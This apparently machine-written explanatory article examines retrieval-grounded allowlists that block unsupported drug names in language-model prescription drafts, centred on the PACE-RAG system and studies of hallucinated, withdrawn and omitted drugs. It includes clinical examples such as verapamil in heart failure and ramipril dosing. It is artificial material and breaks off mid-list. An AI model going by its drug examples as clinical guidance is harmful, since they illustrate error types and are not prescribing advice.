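# Retrieval-grounded allowlists as a safeguard against hallucinated drug recommendations from language models

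## Background: language models that recommend drugs

A retrieval-grounded allowlist is a safeguard for language models that draft prescriptions. It limits the new drugs a model may propose to those that appear in records or documents returned by a search for that patient. It is meant to keep hallucinations, plausible statements that are false or unsupported, out of the prescription.

In drug recommendation, a program receives a patient's record and returns a set of drugs or drug classes for a clinician to consider. Huh, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE-RAG*, describe the most complete published system with a retrieval-grounded allowlist, and they model the task on an outpatient visit. The input is the note from the current visit, notes from up to three earlier visits and the drugs the patient already takes. At such a visit, a physician keeps most existing drugs, adds some for new or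 worsening symptoms and stops those that no longer suit the patient. The program must produce the resulting list, with drug names and short reasons but no doses. Huh and colleagues call their system a research prototype and say that any real use would need prospective clinical validation and oversight by qualified professionals.

Older recommendation programs could not invent a drug because they chose from a fixed list. SafeDrug, a neural network from 2021 that newer systems still use as a comparison, scores every entry on its list and returns the best ones. Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Dual-Role Deliberation for Medication Recommendation from Clinical Records*, ran it on US hospital records with a list of 131 drug classes. A language model can read a physician's notes as written, which SafeDrug cannot, and it can work without training on the hospital's own data. But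 it writes free text, so its answer can be anything, including a made-up drug name. An allowlist restores some of the protection of a fixed list.

### Why a model writes drug names without support

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces hallucination to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns to imitate a very large body of text. This works well for facts that follow a pattern, such as spelling, but badly for arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which a model can only memorize. The paper derives a lower bound on hallucination for such facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthdays. Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for that response, so guessing improves the model's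 score. The prompt that produces PACE-RAG's first draft also favors guessing, since it requires at least one drug.

Drug names also make a wrong guess hard to spot. Under the World Health Organization's naming scheme, related drugs share an ending, such as "-cillin" for antibiotics in the penicillin family. In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) joined real endings to meaningless stems to make fictitious drugs such as "dimicillin", then asked ten models what they were. Although one of the multiple-choice options was that the drug does not exist, the models chose the definition that fitted the ending more often than for pure nonsense words, and some even accepted "tablecillin" as a medicine. The researchers read 70 answers that treated a fictitious drug as real and found that about 79% contained facts about actual drugs.

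The questions given to these models already contained the invented names, so the results do not measure how often a model would invent a name like "dimicillin" unprompted. They do suggest that asking a model to proofread its own draft is a weak check.

Evidence on how often models invent drug names is mixed, and the rate seems to depend on what information the model is given. *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (2026) examined 135 letters asking insurers to cover a treatment, each based on a supplied case description. None of the letters named a drug that was missing from the description. *A comparative study of the performance of different large language models* used China's pharmacist licensing examination and reports that several models made up drug names when questions were obscure or detailed. In *RxScribe Bench* (2026), four recent models transcribed Indian outpatient prescriptions,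 and none came close to eliminating fabrications about the medicines. Most of the errors were in the generic name, which is never printed on the prescription, so the model has to supply it from memory. The models more often invented an active ingredient in an otherwise real entry than an entire drug.

Recommending a new drug is more like filling in that missing generic name than writing the insurance letter, because the patient's record does not contain the right answer. A model can also fail by recommending a real drug that nothing in the case supports.

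### What retrieval changes, and the case for a gate

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches a store of guidelines, articles or past patient records and adds the best matches to the prompt for the model to use in its answer. *Development of retrieval-augmented generation–based large language model for drug-induced liver injury* describes a case in which OpenAI's GPT-4o graded how likely the epilepsy drug phenytoin is to injure the liver. The model gave phenytoin a D without retrieval, but gave the correct grade, an A, which marks a well-known cause, when the prompt included passages from LiverTox, a reference work on such injuries.

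In *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI*, Basu and Huynh (2026) reviewed 44 studies and found that retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) cut hallucinations by 30–50%, leaving at least half of them. The studies defined and measured hallucination differently, so the range is rough.

Retrieval adds passages to the model's input but doesn't change how it generates an answer. The passages make some words more likely, but the model's training still influences the answer, so it can recommend a drug that appears nowhere in them. In *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, Zhao, Miao and colleagues make the same point about retrieval systems in health care generally: retrieval alone does not ensure that the evidence is relevant, that it supports the model's claims or that the output is safe. Of the 157 studies they reviewed,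 only 41 measured whether answers were faithful to the evidence, and 140 tested their systems only offline, away from clinical work.

A gate closes this gap by comparing the finished draft with the allowlist and blocking any new drug that is not on it. It then matters less whether the model used the evidence, because an unsupported name must still pass a separate check.

Hospitals have long done a similar check by hand. A hospital formulary is the list of medicines that the hospital approves for routine use. A committee of physicians and pharmacists maintains it, weighing effectiveness, safety and cost, and a prescriber who wants something else usually has to ask for an exception. A formulary would block "dimicillin" as reliably as software would, but because the list is largely the same for everyone, it would not block a listed drug that is wrong for a particular patient. A retrieval-grounded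 allowlist is narrower because a program builds a new one for each patient, but it does so in seconds and no committee reviews the list before it is used.

### Naming drugs: the ATC system

Comparing a draft with a list requires both to name drugs in the same way. Many systems use the Anatomical Therapeutic Chemical (ATC) classification, which sorts active substances into five levels. As the WHO Collaborating Centre for Drug Statistics Methodology's *Structure and principles* explains, the first level has fourteen main groups, the levels below it divide those groups by therapeutic use, pharmacology or chemistry, and the fifth is the single substance. Pramipexole, a common drug for Parkinson's disease, has the code N04BC05. KEGG's *Pramipexole* entry, in a Japanese database of genes and drugs, lists its place at every level:

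| Level | Code | Name |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | N | Nervous system |
| 2 | N04 | Anti-Parkinson drugs |
| 3 | N04B | Dopaminergic agents |
| 4 | N04BC | Dopamine agonists |
| 5 | N04BC05 | Pramipexole |

The level at which a drug is named determines how specific a recommendation is. "Dopamine agonists" covers pramipexole, ropinirole and several others, so the clinician still has to choose one. A drug's class also doesn't reliably indicate its use. The WHO centre warns that one ATC group may include medicines with many different indications, and that drugs with similar uses may be in different groups.

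### Two sets of patient records

Huh and colleagues tested PACE-RAG on two very different datasets. One, MIMIC-IV, is a research database of admissions to a hospital in Boston. After they dropped records whose drug codes they could not map to ATC, 196,501 patients and 462,733 admissions remained. They set aside 391 patients with 1,094 admissions for testing, and the program searches the remaining records. For this dataset, the model receives lists of diagnoses without physicians' notes and outputs drug classes such as "Heparin group". The test admissions contain 254 classes.

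The other dataset comes from Haeundae Paik Hospital in Korea and covers only Parkinson's disease. Of 947 patients, Huh and colleagues excluded 617 who lacked records of a first or a follow-up visit, which left 330 patients and 4,216 visits. The search store holds 266 of these patients, and the other 64, with 767 visits, form the test set. The researchers used Google's translation service to translate the physicians' notes from Korean into English. Each note has four parts: what the patient reports, what the physician observes, the assessment and the plan. For the visit being tested, the researchers removed the plan and asked the model to supply the plan's drugs, this time by individual name. The test set contains only 24 drugs.

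In both datasets, no patient appears on both sides of the split, so the program cannot look up a test patient's own later visits. The Korean test set is still small. Its 767 visits average about twelve per patient, so a few patients with unusual treatment could shift the scores.

### Scoring a recommendation

The usual test compares the program's list with what the physician prescribed. Suppose a physician prescribed levodopa, amantadine, entacapone and pramipexole, and the program recommended levodopa, amantadine, entacapone, ropinirole and quetiapine. Precision is the share of recommended drugs that the physician also prescribed, here three of five. Recall is the share of prescribed drugs that the program also recommended, here three of four. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low.

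The drug-drug interaction (DDI) rate ignores the physician's list altogether. *OntoMedRec* (2024) defines it as the percentage of drug pairs in the recommendation that have known interactions. Five drugs make ten pairs. Suppose the reference list flags two of them, quetiapine with levodopa and quetiapine with ropinirole:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 3 of 5 | 0.60 |
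| Recall | 3 of 4 | 0.75 |
| F1 score | 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 ÷ (0.60 + 0.75) | 0.67 |
| DDI rate | 2 of 10 pairs | 0.20 |

Ropinirole and pramipexole in the example are both dopamine agonists, and a neurologist might accept either, but exact-name scoring penalizes the program for choosing the wrong one. If the scoring used ATC's fourth level instead, the two would match and F1 would rise to 0.89 for the same recommendation. Real results vary just as much with the scoring method. Jiang and colleagues report a 57.7% improvement over SafeDrug in F1 when they score by class, but a 1.5% improvement when they score by exact name with Jaccard similarity, a related measure that divides the number of matching drugs by the number of distinct drugs on the two lists together. They caution that the two figures are not directly comparable.

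Copying the prescription from the patient's previous visit can also produce high agreement. On the Korean data, a program that does only this reaches an F1 of 80.06 out of 100, while the full PACE-RAG system reaches 80.84. Parkinson's prescriptions change slowly, so most of the score comes from drugs the patient was already taking. A gate acts on new drugs, and the overall F1 score is a very poor measure of how well a system recommends those. On MIMIC-IV, copying falls further behind, scoring 40.57 to PACE-RAG's 47.22.

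The physician's list is not necessarily right either. In the Korean data, the physicians' own prescriptions have a DDI rate of about 24%, against 7% in MIMIC-IV. Some of the interacting pairs will be deliberate choices under monitoring and some may be mistakes, but reproducing either kind raises a program's F1. F1 also doesn't distinguish between kinds of departure from the list, so an invented drug lowers precision exactly as much as a sensible alternative.

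The DDI rate also has limitations. A prescription for a single drug always gets the best possible score, zero, even if that drug is dangerous for someone with failing kidneys. The rate can make a program look safer than it is if the program screens its own output with the same interaction rules. Jiang and colleagues built such a program, so they also checked its prescriptions against two independent sets of prescribing rules. One was the Beers Criteria, a US list of drugs that are potentially inappropriate for people aged 65 and over. Their program produced 61% fewer prescriptions flagged under those criteria than RETAIN, an older neural network. That is better evidence of safety than agreement with the record, but none of these measures shows how the drugs affected patients.

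### The safeguard in outline

The model first proposes a prescription, called the draft. A gate then removes each new drug that is not on the patient's allowlist. A separate rule, forced retention, carries every drug in the patient's active history (the drugs they are currently recorded as taking) into the final prescription. A decision log marks each drug as kept, added or removed, sometimes with a reason, so that a clinician can check what the program did.

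## Which wrong recommendations an allowlist can stop

How well the gate protects a patient depends on the type of error in the draft. The table below sorts wrong recommendations into six kinds and shows how an ideal allowlist would handle each. "Ideal" means that the search finds everything relevant in the store, the names match perfectly, and the gate blocks every unlisted drug.

| What is wrong | Example | Does an ideal allowlist stop it? |
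|---|---|---|
| The drug does not exist | "Dimicillin" for a chest infection | Yes |
| The drug is withdrawn or banned | Rofecoxib for arthritis | Only if the store is current |
| Nothing supports the drug for this condition | An opioid for a simple urinary tract infection | Only if the list is specific to the condition |
| The drug suits the condition but is unsafe for this patient | Verapamil for an irregular heartbeat in someone with heart failure | No |
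| The drug is right but the dose is wrong | Ramipril at 2.5 mg a day instead of 3.75 mg | No |
| A needed drug is missing | Methotrexate without folic acid | No |

### Drugs that do not exist

No physician has prescribed the invented drug dimicillin and no guideline recommends it, so a search of genuine records or guidelines can't put it on the allowlist. The gate removes it without using any pharmacological data. An invented name can get onto the list only if it is already in the store, which could happen if a model wrote some of the stored notes and nobody checked them.

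A model's explanation does little to help a clinician spot an invented drug name. When Mo and colleagues asked small models to explain their answers about 70 fictitious drugs, Meditron3-7B, a model with extra medical training, chose the definition that fitted the name's ending for 42 of them. It mentioned the ending in only two of those explanations, so a clinician would rarely learn that the model had guessed from the name. When asked to reason before answering, models accepted fewer fictitious drugs but also rejected some real ones.

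Models can also have little specific knowledge of real drugs. Ai2's *When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026) gives the same study's results for Olmo 3, a small Ai2 model. Depending on the task, Olmo 3 showed little sign of drug-specific knowledge for 51–59% of the real drugs tested, and seemed to rely on the name's ending for another 12–18%. Larger models probably have knowledge of more drugs, but they still fabricate information. *RxScribe Bench* tested models including GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Muse Spark 1.2. Muse Spark made the fewest fabrications of every type. Gemini fabricated fewer medication entries than GPT-5.6 but more entries overall, because it filled in more fields. A model's fabrication rate therefore depends partly on how often it leaves fields blank.

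*Drug or Pokémon?* (Henry, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can recognize fabricated medications. Mo and colleagues report that models in that study mistook Pokémon names in medication lists for real drugs.

None of this evidence shows how often invented drug names appear in prescription drafts. The allowlist blocks nearly all of them, but the best current models may seldom produce them.

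### Withdrawn and banned drugs

Rofecoxib was a popular arthritis painkiller until its maker withdrew it worldwide in 2004 because of cardiovascular risks. A store of patient records from 2003 would put it on the allowlist, since physicians were then prescribing it for arthritis, but a store of recent records would not. If the store holds documents, a program that lists every drug named in the retrieved text could allow rofecoxib even if the documents are current, because articles about the withdrawal mention it. The list has to be limited to drugs that the evidence recommends or that physicians recently prescribed.

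Osama, Amjad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, measured how readily models recommend such drugs. They used DrugBank, a drug database, to write 103 multiple-choice questions. The most plausible answer to each was a drug that regulators had since banned, one that had left the market, or one that now carried a black box warning, the strongest warning the US regulator issues. The safe response was to refuse. Five open models answered each question directly, then again with an audit. In the audit, the same model proposed an answer, extracted the drug's name, and used web search results to judge whether the drug was banned or withdrawn. If it found a problem, it tried another option, up to three times, and refused if none was safe.

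| Model | Definite answer, no audit | Definite answer, with audit | Chose the once-correct drug, no audit | Chose the once-correct drug, with audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 99% | 38% | 97% | 34% |
| Llama 3 8B | 98% | 39% | 92% | 31% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 41% | 77% | 31% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90% | 36% | 80% | 28% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 99% | 36% | 84% | 26% |

The first two columns of percentages show what Osama and colleagues call the hallucination error rate. It appears to count any definite answer as an error, since it is higher than the share of answers that chose the once-correct drug. By this measure the audit cut errors by 53 to 63 percentage points, but at least a quarter of answers still named the once-correct drug. This may be partly because between 14% and 26% of the calls to the audit's components failed.

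The test's design probably exaggerates the audit's benefit. Without the audit, the prompt required the model to explain why "the correct option is correct" and to end with a letter, which left no room to refuse. The audited version could refuse, and that alone may explain some of the improvement. No question had a safe answer, so a program that refused everything would have scored perfectly. The test therefore can't show how many good drugs an audit would block. A black box warning doesn't take a drug off the market, so refusing to recommend a drug that has one is sometimes the wrong decision.

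The audit also approves any drug unless the search finds something against it, whereas an allowlist requires the search to find something in the drug's favor. When a search returns nothing, the audit therefore lets a banned drug through. An allowlist blocks the banned drug, but it also blocks good drugs when a search fails.

Osama and colleagues also tried a few questions on newer commercial models with web browsing turned on (ChatGPT-5.1, ChatGPT-5.3, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro). In one exchange, GPT-5.3 described a drug as withdrawn but still recommended it. The questions were too few to estimate an error rate, but this exchange shows that a model can fail to act on a fact supplied by retrieval.

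In another of their examples, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose bromfenac as an oral painkiller. Bromfenac is no longer sold for that use, but eye doctors still prescribe it as drops. If the allowlist contains only drug names, a record of someone using the drops could let the pill through.

### Real drugs with no support for the condition

Most wrongly recommended drugs are real and legal. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) gives the example of a patient with an uncomplicated urinary tract infection, for whom a urine test and a standard antibiotic are appropriate but an opioid for the pain is not. Opioids are legal and common in hospital records, so a hospital formulary would allow one.

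An allowlist built from similar patients' records is narrower, but it may still include drugs for unrelated conditions. One of the retrieved patients might have had the same infection and a broken hip, and received an opioid for the hip. If the program adds every drug from that patient's record, the opioid ends up on the list for the infection. To exclude it, the program needs some link between drug and condition, such as a physician's note giving the reason for the prescription. The Boston data used to test PACE-RAG lack such notes, which makes the link hard to establish.

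A model can recommend a real drug based on evidence for other drugs with similar names. When Mo and colleagues asked a version of Olmo 3 about seliciclib, an experimental cancer compound, it described the targets, trials and evidence of other "-ciclib" drugs, some of which are established treatments for breast cancer. A reader would find the case for seliciclib plausible even though none of the trials tested it. An allowlist built for breast cancer would stop this recommendation, because the retrieved patients would have received the established drugs instead.

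### Unsafe drugs, wrong doses and missing drugs

The remaining kinds of error pass even an ideal allowlist. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) contains real examples of each.

One of their patients was a 76-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation, a common irregular heartbeat, who was taking verapamil to slow her heart rate. She also had heart failure, in which verapamil can be dangerous. A search for patients with atrial fibrillation would find many who take verapamil, so the drug would be on her allowlist. Catching this requires a separate check of each drug against the patient's other conditions.

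Retrieval from past records can make an unsafe choice look supported, because physicians write unsafe prescriptions too. In the English data, 2,279 of 200,000 patients had at some point since 2020 matched a warning rule for people with asthma who take a beta blocker, which can worsen asthma.

Rules like that one could run alongside the gate, but their flags also require judgment. A clinician who reviewed 73 patients flagged by eight such rules agreed in only 51 cases that the problem called for action. The clinician agreed in all six cases involving verapamil or the related drug diltiazem in heart failure, but in only six of ten involving beta blockers in asthma. A program that blocked every flagged drug would therefore block some that the clinician considered acceptable.

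A check that compares only drug names cannot catch dose errors. A 56-year-old woman needed 3.75 mg of ramipril, a blood pressure drug. No single tablet contains that dose, so she was taking a 2.5 mg tablet and a 1.25 mg tablet. The model mistook the second tablet for a duplicate and recommended stopping it, which would have cut her dose by a third. The check would miss this error because ramipril is on the list both before and after the change.

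Dose errors can be far larger than that. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Watch out for fake, AI-generated medical information* describes an older ChatGPT answer whose calculation could have led to a dose 1,000 times too low. In *A comparative study of the performance of different large language models*, several models made up doses. PACE-RAG avoids dose errors by giving no doses, which leaves the choice of dose entirely to the clinician.

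The gate also cannot correct omissions, because it only removes drugs. People who take methotrexate for arthritis usually need folic acid to limit its side effects, and in several cases the model did not detect that it was missing. Having folic acid on the allowlist makes no difference unless the model proposes it. A factual error can also cause an omission. Basu and Huynh give the example of a model stating that aspirin is contraindicated in a heart attack. A model that acted on this would leave out a standard treatment, and its draft would contain no wrong drug for the gate to remove.

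The gate can also cause omissions. If the search misses the evidence for a needed drug, the gate removes that drug from a correct draft.

### What kinds of mistakes models make with real patients

Whether these gaps matter depends on how often each kind of error occurs. Normand and colleagues provide the best evidence, because they used real patient records and examined every failure. They had data on 2,125,549 adults in Cheshire and Merseyside, in north-west England, and drew 300 patients from a test set of 200,000. A hundred had matched a warning rule for dangerous prescribing, such as methotrexate without folic acid. Another hundred matched no rule but resembled the first group in age, sex, number of prescriptions and recent contact with their doctors. The last hundred also matched no rule, and the researchers chose 50 whom the model had flagged and 50 whom it had cleared. They excluded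 23 patients with poor data, which left 277.

The model, gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025, received each patient's coded record and had to identify medication problems and propose what to do. It had no physicians' free-text notes and no drug reference to search. An experienced clinician then judged its answers.

The clinician found a significant problem in 206 patients, and the model had flagged all of them, a sensitivity of 100%. It also correctly cleared 59 of the 71 patients without a problem, a specificity of 83.1%. But the model was much better at detecting that a patient had a problem than at identifying what it was. It correctly identified all the problems in 121 of the 206 patients, and proposed the right intervention for 71 of those 121. With the 59 patients it correctly cleared, that makes 130 fully correct answers out of 277, or 46.9%.

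Even these figures probably overstate the model's accuracy. The clinician could see the model's answers while judging them, which makes agreement more likely. When the researchers ran the model ten times on the same patients, its answers often changed, especially for patients it had first cleared. They estimated from this that its yes-or-no verdicts should have been right at most about 87.8% of the time, yet the clinician agreed with 95.7% of them. However, the sample contains a much larger share of complicated patients than the general population, and the model did worse on people who took more drugs.

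The researchers then sorted 178 failures, from 148 patients, into five patterns:

| Failure pattern | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence when information is uncertain | 51 | Stopping a contraceptive because of a pregnancy recorded five months earlier, without checking whether the patient was still pregnant |
| Following a guideline that does not suit the patient | 49 | Restarting four heart drugs in a frail 80-year-old who had come off them nine months earlier |
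| Misunderstanding how care works in practice | 30 | Treating two strengths of ramipril as a duplicate |
| Sensible reasoning from false facts | 25 | Mistaking Monomil XL, a brand of angina drug, for an opioid |
| Right goal, unsafe way of getting there | 23 | Stopping the antidepressant amitriptyline at once instead of tapering it |

Only the 25 failures from false facts reflect missing or incorrect knowledge. The other 153, about six times as many, are failures to apply knowledge to the patient. Normand and colleagues conclude that bigger knowledge bases and better retrieval would not fix most of the failures.

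An allowlist would catch even fewer failures than that ratio suggests. Of the 25 factual failures, 11 involved wrong guideline thresholds and 5 involved wrong beliefs about what a medicine contains. Monomil XL is a real drug that the patient was already taking, so an allowlist would have had no new name to block. A lookup in an official drug dictionary would have been more useful.

The gate also would not have helped in many cases where the model did add a drug. The four drugs for the frail woman are standard treatment for heart disease. In another case, the model proposed apixaban, a standard blood thinner for atrial fibrillation, without first assessing the patient's risk of bleeding. A condition-specific allowlist would very likely contain all five drugs. In many of the other failures, the model stopped a drug too hastily, which forced retention is meant to prevent.

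The six-to-one ratio is uncertain for three reasons. The model reviewed existing prescriptions, and a model that drafts new ones has more opportunities to name a wrong drug. Some failures classed as poor reasoning may have come from missing information, since the records did not include notes on a patient's wishes or prognosis. The prompt also required a specific action and ruled out vague advice, which may have encouraged overconfidence.

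However, the prompt told the model that physicians often combine tablets to reach a dose, and the model still misread the two ramipril prescriptions. Extra medical training did not help much either. On an automated score from 0 to 1, MedGemma, a medical version of Google's Gemma 3, reached 0.24, compared with 0.20 for the ordinary version and 0.46 for gpt-oss-120b. All of these models are now more than a year old, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes of every kind.

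The clinician judged that 48.3% of the failures would cause no harm if someone followed the advice without review, 43.5% would cause mild harm and 7.5% moderate harm. The only potentially severe one involved the woman with heart failure. The model correctly identified verapamil as dangerous for her, but it recommended stopping the drug immediately without accounting for why she was taking it.

### Harm from omissions

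Wu and colleagues studied a broader task and found that the most serious errors were mainly omissions. They made ten variants of each of 100 cases, which were based on questions that primary care physicians had sent to specialists at Stanford. Panels of physicians rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, by how much good or harm each would do. Leaving out an essential action counted as an error, just as recommending a dangerous one did. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians who rated the action gave it the most extreme score.

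The main comparison covered 20 language models and four clinical tools that use retrieval. The models in the wider study include GPT-5.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Google's MedGemma family. Depending on the system, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases contained a potentially severe error, and omissions made up more than 80% of these errors. But the actions included tests, referrals and advice to patients as well as drugs, and many of the omissions across all severities concerned advice and follow-up. The grading also often counted an action as missing if the answer only implied it. The share of severe errors caused by a missing drug could therefore be much lower than 80%.

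The four retrieval tools had the lowest rates of severe error. This can be reconciled with the conclusion of Normand and colleagues that better retrieval would leave most failures in place, because the English study did not test retrieval and the commercial tools differ from ordinary models in more than retrieval. Wu and colleagues suspect, for example, that the tools already contain carefully written instructions for giving medical advice. Guidelines retrieved before the model writes its draft may also lead it to include steps it would otherwise omit. A gate that only deletes drugs afterward cannot reduce omissions in this way.

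How much models leave out also varies with the subject. *IatroBench* (2026) scores the harm from omissions on a scale from 0 to 4 (worst) for Llama 4, DeepSeek, Mistral, Gemini, GPT-5.2 and Opus. In one scenario about reducing the harm from risky behavior, GPT-5.2 scored 4, while the other five scored 1 or 2. In several other scenarios, GPT-5.2 scored 0. Many of these scores come from a single answer, so they are better evidence that scores vary widely between scenarios than of which model is safest.

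Wu and colleagues also calculated that doing nothing for the patient had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any model they tested. A very strict allowlist pushes prescriptions toward doing nothing, since blocking every newly prescribed drug removes hallucinations but also leaves the patient without new treatment.

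## How the gate decides, step by step

In PACE-RAG, the steps before the gate largely determine which new drugs it lets through. Huh and colleagues use one language model throughout, with a different prompt for each task, and ordinary software for the search.

### From the note to the prescription

The model first writes a draft from the current note, the earlier notes and the active history. Starting with the drugs the patient already takes, it can keep, add or stop drugs, giving a reason of at most ten words for each. It does this before seeing any other patient's records. Huh and colleagues chose this order because a model that reads similar cases while prescribing tends to copy the most common drugs in them.

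Next, the model chooses up to two phrases from the current note to search with. Each phrase must be copied word for word and describe a problem that is new, worsening or unresolved. The copying rule is meant to keep the model from searching for a symptom the patient doesn't have. "Parkinson's disease" alone is too broad, since every patient in the Korean store has it, but "Parkinson's disease with severe resting tremor" is acceptable. In the Boston data, the phrases are diagnoses, such as "Acute kidney failure".

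If the patient is stable or improving, the model must return no phrases. Without a phrase, no search runs, so the allowlist is empty and the gate blocks every new drug. That works well for a patient who needs no change, but a stable patient may need a preventive drug, such as folic acid alongside methotrexate, and the gate would remove it even if the model drafted it.

For each phrase, the program retrieves the records of up to seven similar patients. The model reads them and lists the drugs that physicians newly added for that problem. It must leave out drugs those patients were already taking and drugs they received for something else. If the records do not clearly show that physicians added a drug, it must return an empty list. For the Boston data, Huh and colleagues also admit drug classes that routinely accompany a diagnosis in hospital, such as heparins and laxatives. The lists for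 the two phrases together make up the allowlist.

The gate first copies every drug in the active history into the final prescription and logs each one as kept. It then checks each remaining drug in the draft, adding it if that exact name is on the allowlist and removing it otherwise. A language model carries out both steps by following a prompt that describes the draft as "just a guess".

Huh and colleagues also describe a looser rule that lets the gate stop an existing drug if the note documents a side effect or a contraindication. Their published gate prompt doesn't include this exception, so the rule below follows the prompt.

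Last, the model writes a summary for the clinician. It describes the patient, lists key words, outlines the evidence from similar cases and gives a reason for each drug in the final prescription. The summary cannot change the prescription, and it is not an exact record of how the program chose the drugs. In one published example, a patient with parkinsonism and a past stroke says "My leg still feels numb". The summary lists five key words, including "Leg numbness", but the program searches with at most two phrases, copied word for word. The summary may also omit drugs that the gate refused, so a clinician who wants to see them has to read the decision log.

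### The rule in sets

Call the active history H, the draft D, the allowlist A and the final prescription F. The gate's rule is then:

F = H ∪ (D ∩ A)

The symbol ∪ joins two sets, and ∩ keeps only what they share. The final prescription therefore contains everything the patient already takes, plus every drug that is in both the draft and the allowlist. The removed drugs, R, are those in the draft that are in neither the active history nor the allowlist:

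R = D \ (H ∪ A)

Any drug falls into one of these cases:

| In the active history? | In the draft? | On the allowlist? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes or no | Yes or no | Kept |
| No | Yes | Yes | Added |
| No | Yes | No | Removed |
| No | No | Yes or no | Absent from both the prescription and the log |

Under the rule in the first row, the draft has no influence over drugs the patient already takes. If the model left one out because it was harming the patient, the gate puts it back. "Removed" in the log therefore means only that the gate refused a new suggestion, but a clinician could easily misread it as advice to stop an existing drug.

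The final prescription contains every drug in H and no drug outside H ∪ A, however bad the draft is. The gate's main guarantee is therefore that every new drug comes from the allowlist. This holds only if the rule is enforced as written, and it does not ensure that the allowlist is any good.

### A worked example

A hypothetical patient with Parkinson's disease takes levodopa and carbidopa, which usually come in one tablet but are recorded separately in the Korean data. At her current visit, she reports that her tablets "wear off before the next dose".

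The model drafts a list of levodopa, carbidopa, entacapone and "velicapone", an invented name with the same ending as entacapone. Entacapone is a real drug that prolongs the effect of levodopa. The program searches for cases using the patient's phrase. In the cases it retrieves, physicians had responded to this problem by adding entacapone or rasagiline.

- H = {levodopa, carbidopa}
- D = {levodopa, carbidopa, entacapone, velicapone}
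- A = {entacapone, rasagiline}

Only entacapone is in both D and A, so the final prescription is levodopa, carbidopa and entacapone. The log looks like this:

| Drug | Action | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Levodopa | Kept | In the active history |
| Carbidopa | Kept | In the active history |
| Entacapone | Added | On the allowlist for "wear off before the next dose" |
| Velicapone | Removed | Not in the retrieved evidence |

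PACE-RAG's main gate prompts require only the drug and the action. The reasons follow a simplified prompt that Huh and colleagues also tested.

Rasagiline does not appear in the log. It was on the allowlist, but the model never included it in a draft, so the gate never checked it. A clinician reading the log would not learn that physicians had given it to similar patients.

The log entry for velicapone also doesn't show whether the drug is invented or is a good one that the search missed. If the draft had included safinamide, a real drug that physicians prescribe when levodopa wears off, and none of the retrieved patients had received it, its entry would be the same: removed, not in the retrieved evidence.

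### A needed drug has to pass twice

A new drug reaches the patient only if the model drafts it and the allowlist contains it. Suppose that patients need 100 new drugs between them, that the model drafts 60 of these, and that 70% of those 60 are on the relevant allowlists. The number that get through is:

100 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 42

Of the other 58, the model never proposed 40, and the gate wrongly rejected 18. A perfect search would recover only the 18.

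The 70% has to be the share of *drafted* drugs that are on the list. If models draft 60% of needed drugs and allowlists contain 70% of needed drugs, multiplying the two doesn't reliably give the share that is both drafted and listed. That share could be anywhere from 30% to 60%. It is probably larger than the product, 42%, because a common drug is both easy for a model to recall and likely to turn up in other patients' records. The needed drugs that are neither drafted nor listed will tend to be the unusual ones.

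The gate loses those 18 drugs, but it also removes bad suggestions. Suppose the drafts also contain 50 new drugs that the patients do not need, and 10% of these happen to be on the allowlists. Without the gate, 60 of the 110 new drugs are right, or 55%. With it, 42 of 47 are right, or 89%. Whether the gate is worth using depends on how much harm the 45 unneeded drugs it blocks would have done compared with the loss of the 18 needed ones, and on whether a clinician would have caught either kind of error.

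PACE-RAG's real figures are far lower. On the Korean data, the draft prompt alone correctly adds 5.43% of the drugs that physicians newly prescribed, and the full system adds 0.90%.

The first test is useful because similar patients received many drugs that this patient does not need, and the draft helps narrow the choice. Huh and colleagues tried something close to dropping this test and prescribing everything on the allowlist. They added drugs from the retrieved cases directly to the patient's existing ones, and this scored below the full system on both datasets.

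### When nothing is left

The rule produces an empty prescription when the patient takes no drugs and the gate removes every drug in the draft, which is most likely at a first visit. PACE-RAG's task requires at least one drug, so Huh and colleagues added a fallback clause that lets the model choose from the allowlist.

The clause differs between the two datasets. In the Parkinson's version, the model must pick a drug from the list whenever the final prescription is empty. In the Boston version, it *may* add clearly relevant classes, but only if the list is not empty. The Parkinson's version does not cover the case where the list is also empty. The model then cannot follow the instruction and might make up a drug, which the gate is meant to prevent.

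When the allowlist isn't empty, the fallback still keeps invented names out, because the drug comes from that list. But it no longer requires the model to have proposed the drug for this patient. If the patient in the example had been taking nothing and the model had drafted only velicapone, the gate would have removed it, and the model would have had to choose entacapone or rasagiline. Entacapone only works alongside levodopa, so it would have been useless to her. An empty prescription with a note to the clinician would be safer, and for some patients it would be correct.

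The fallback also does little for patients without a drug history. For these patients in the Korean data, PACE-RAG recommended 3.65% of the drugs that physicians prescribed, the same as the draft prompt alone. TreatRAG, a comparison system, shows the model similar patients' whole prescriptions before it writes. It reached 60%, but only about a quarter of its recommendations were right.

One result from Boston suggests that the system sometimes adds drugs outside the basic rule. The draft prompt alone correctly adds 0.43% of newly prescribed classes, while the full system correctly adds 1.54%. A gate that only deletes drugs cannot raise that share. The extra drugs may come from the fallback, or from an instruction to use the retrieved cases' wording, which could turn a nearly correct class name into an exact match. It may also be that the model did not follow the rules.

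### The safety argument

The case for relying on this safeguard needs six premises:

1. Dangerous inventions are off the allowlist.
2. Needed drugs are on it.
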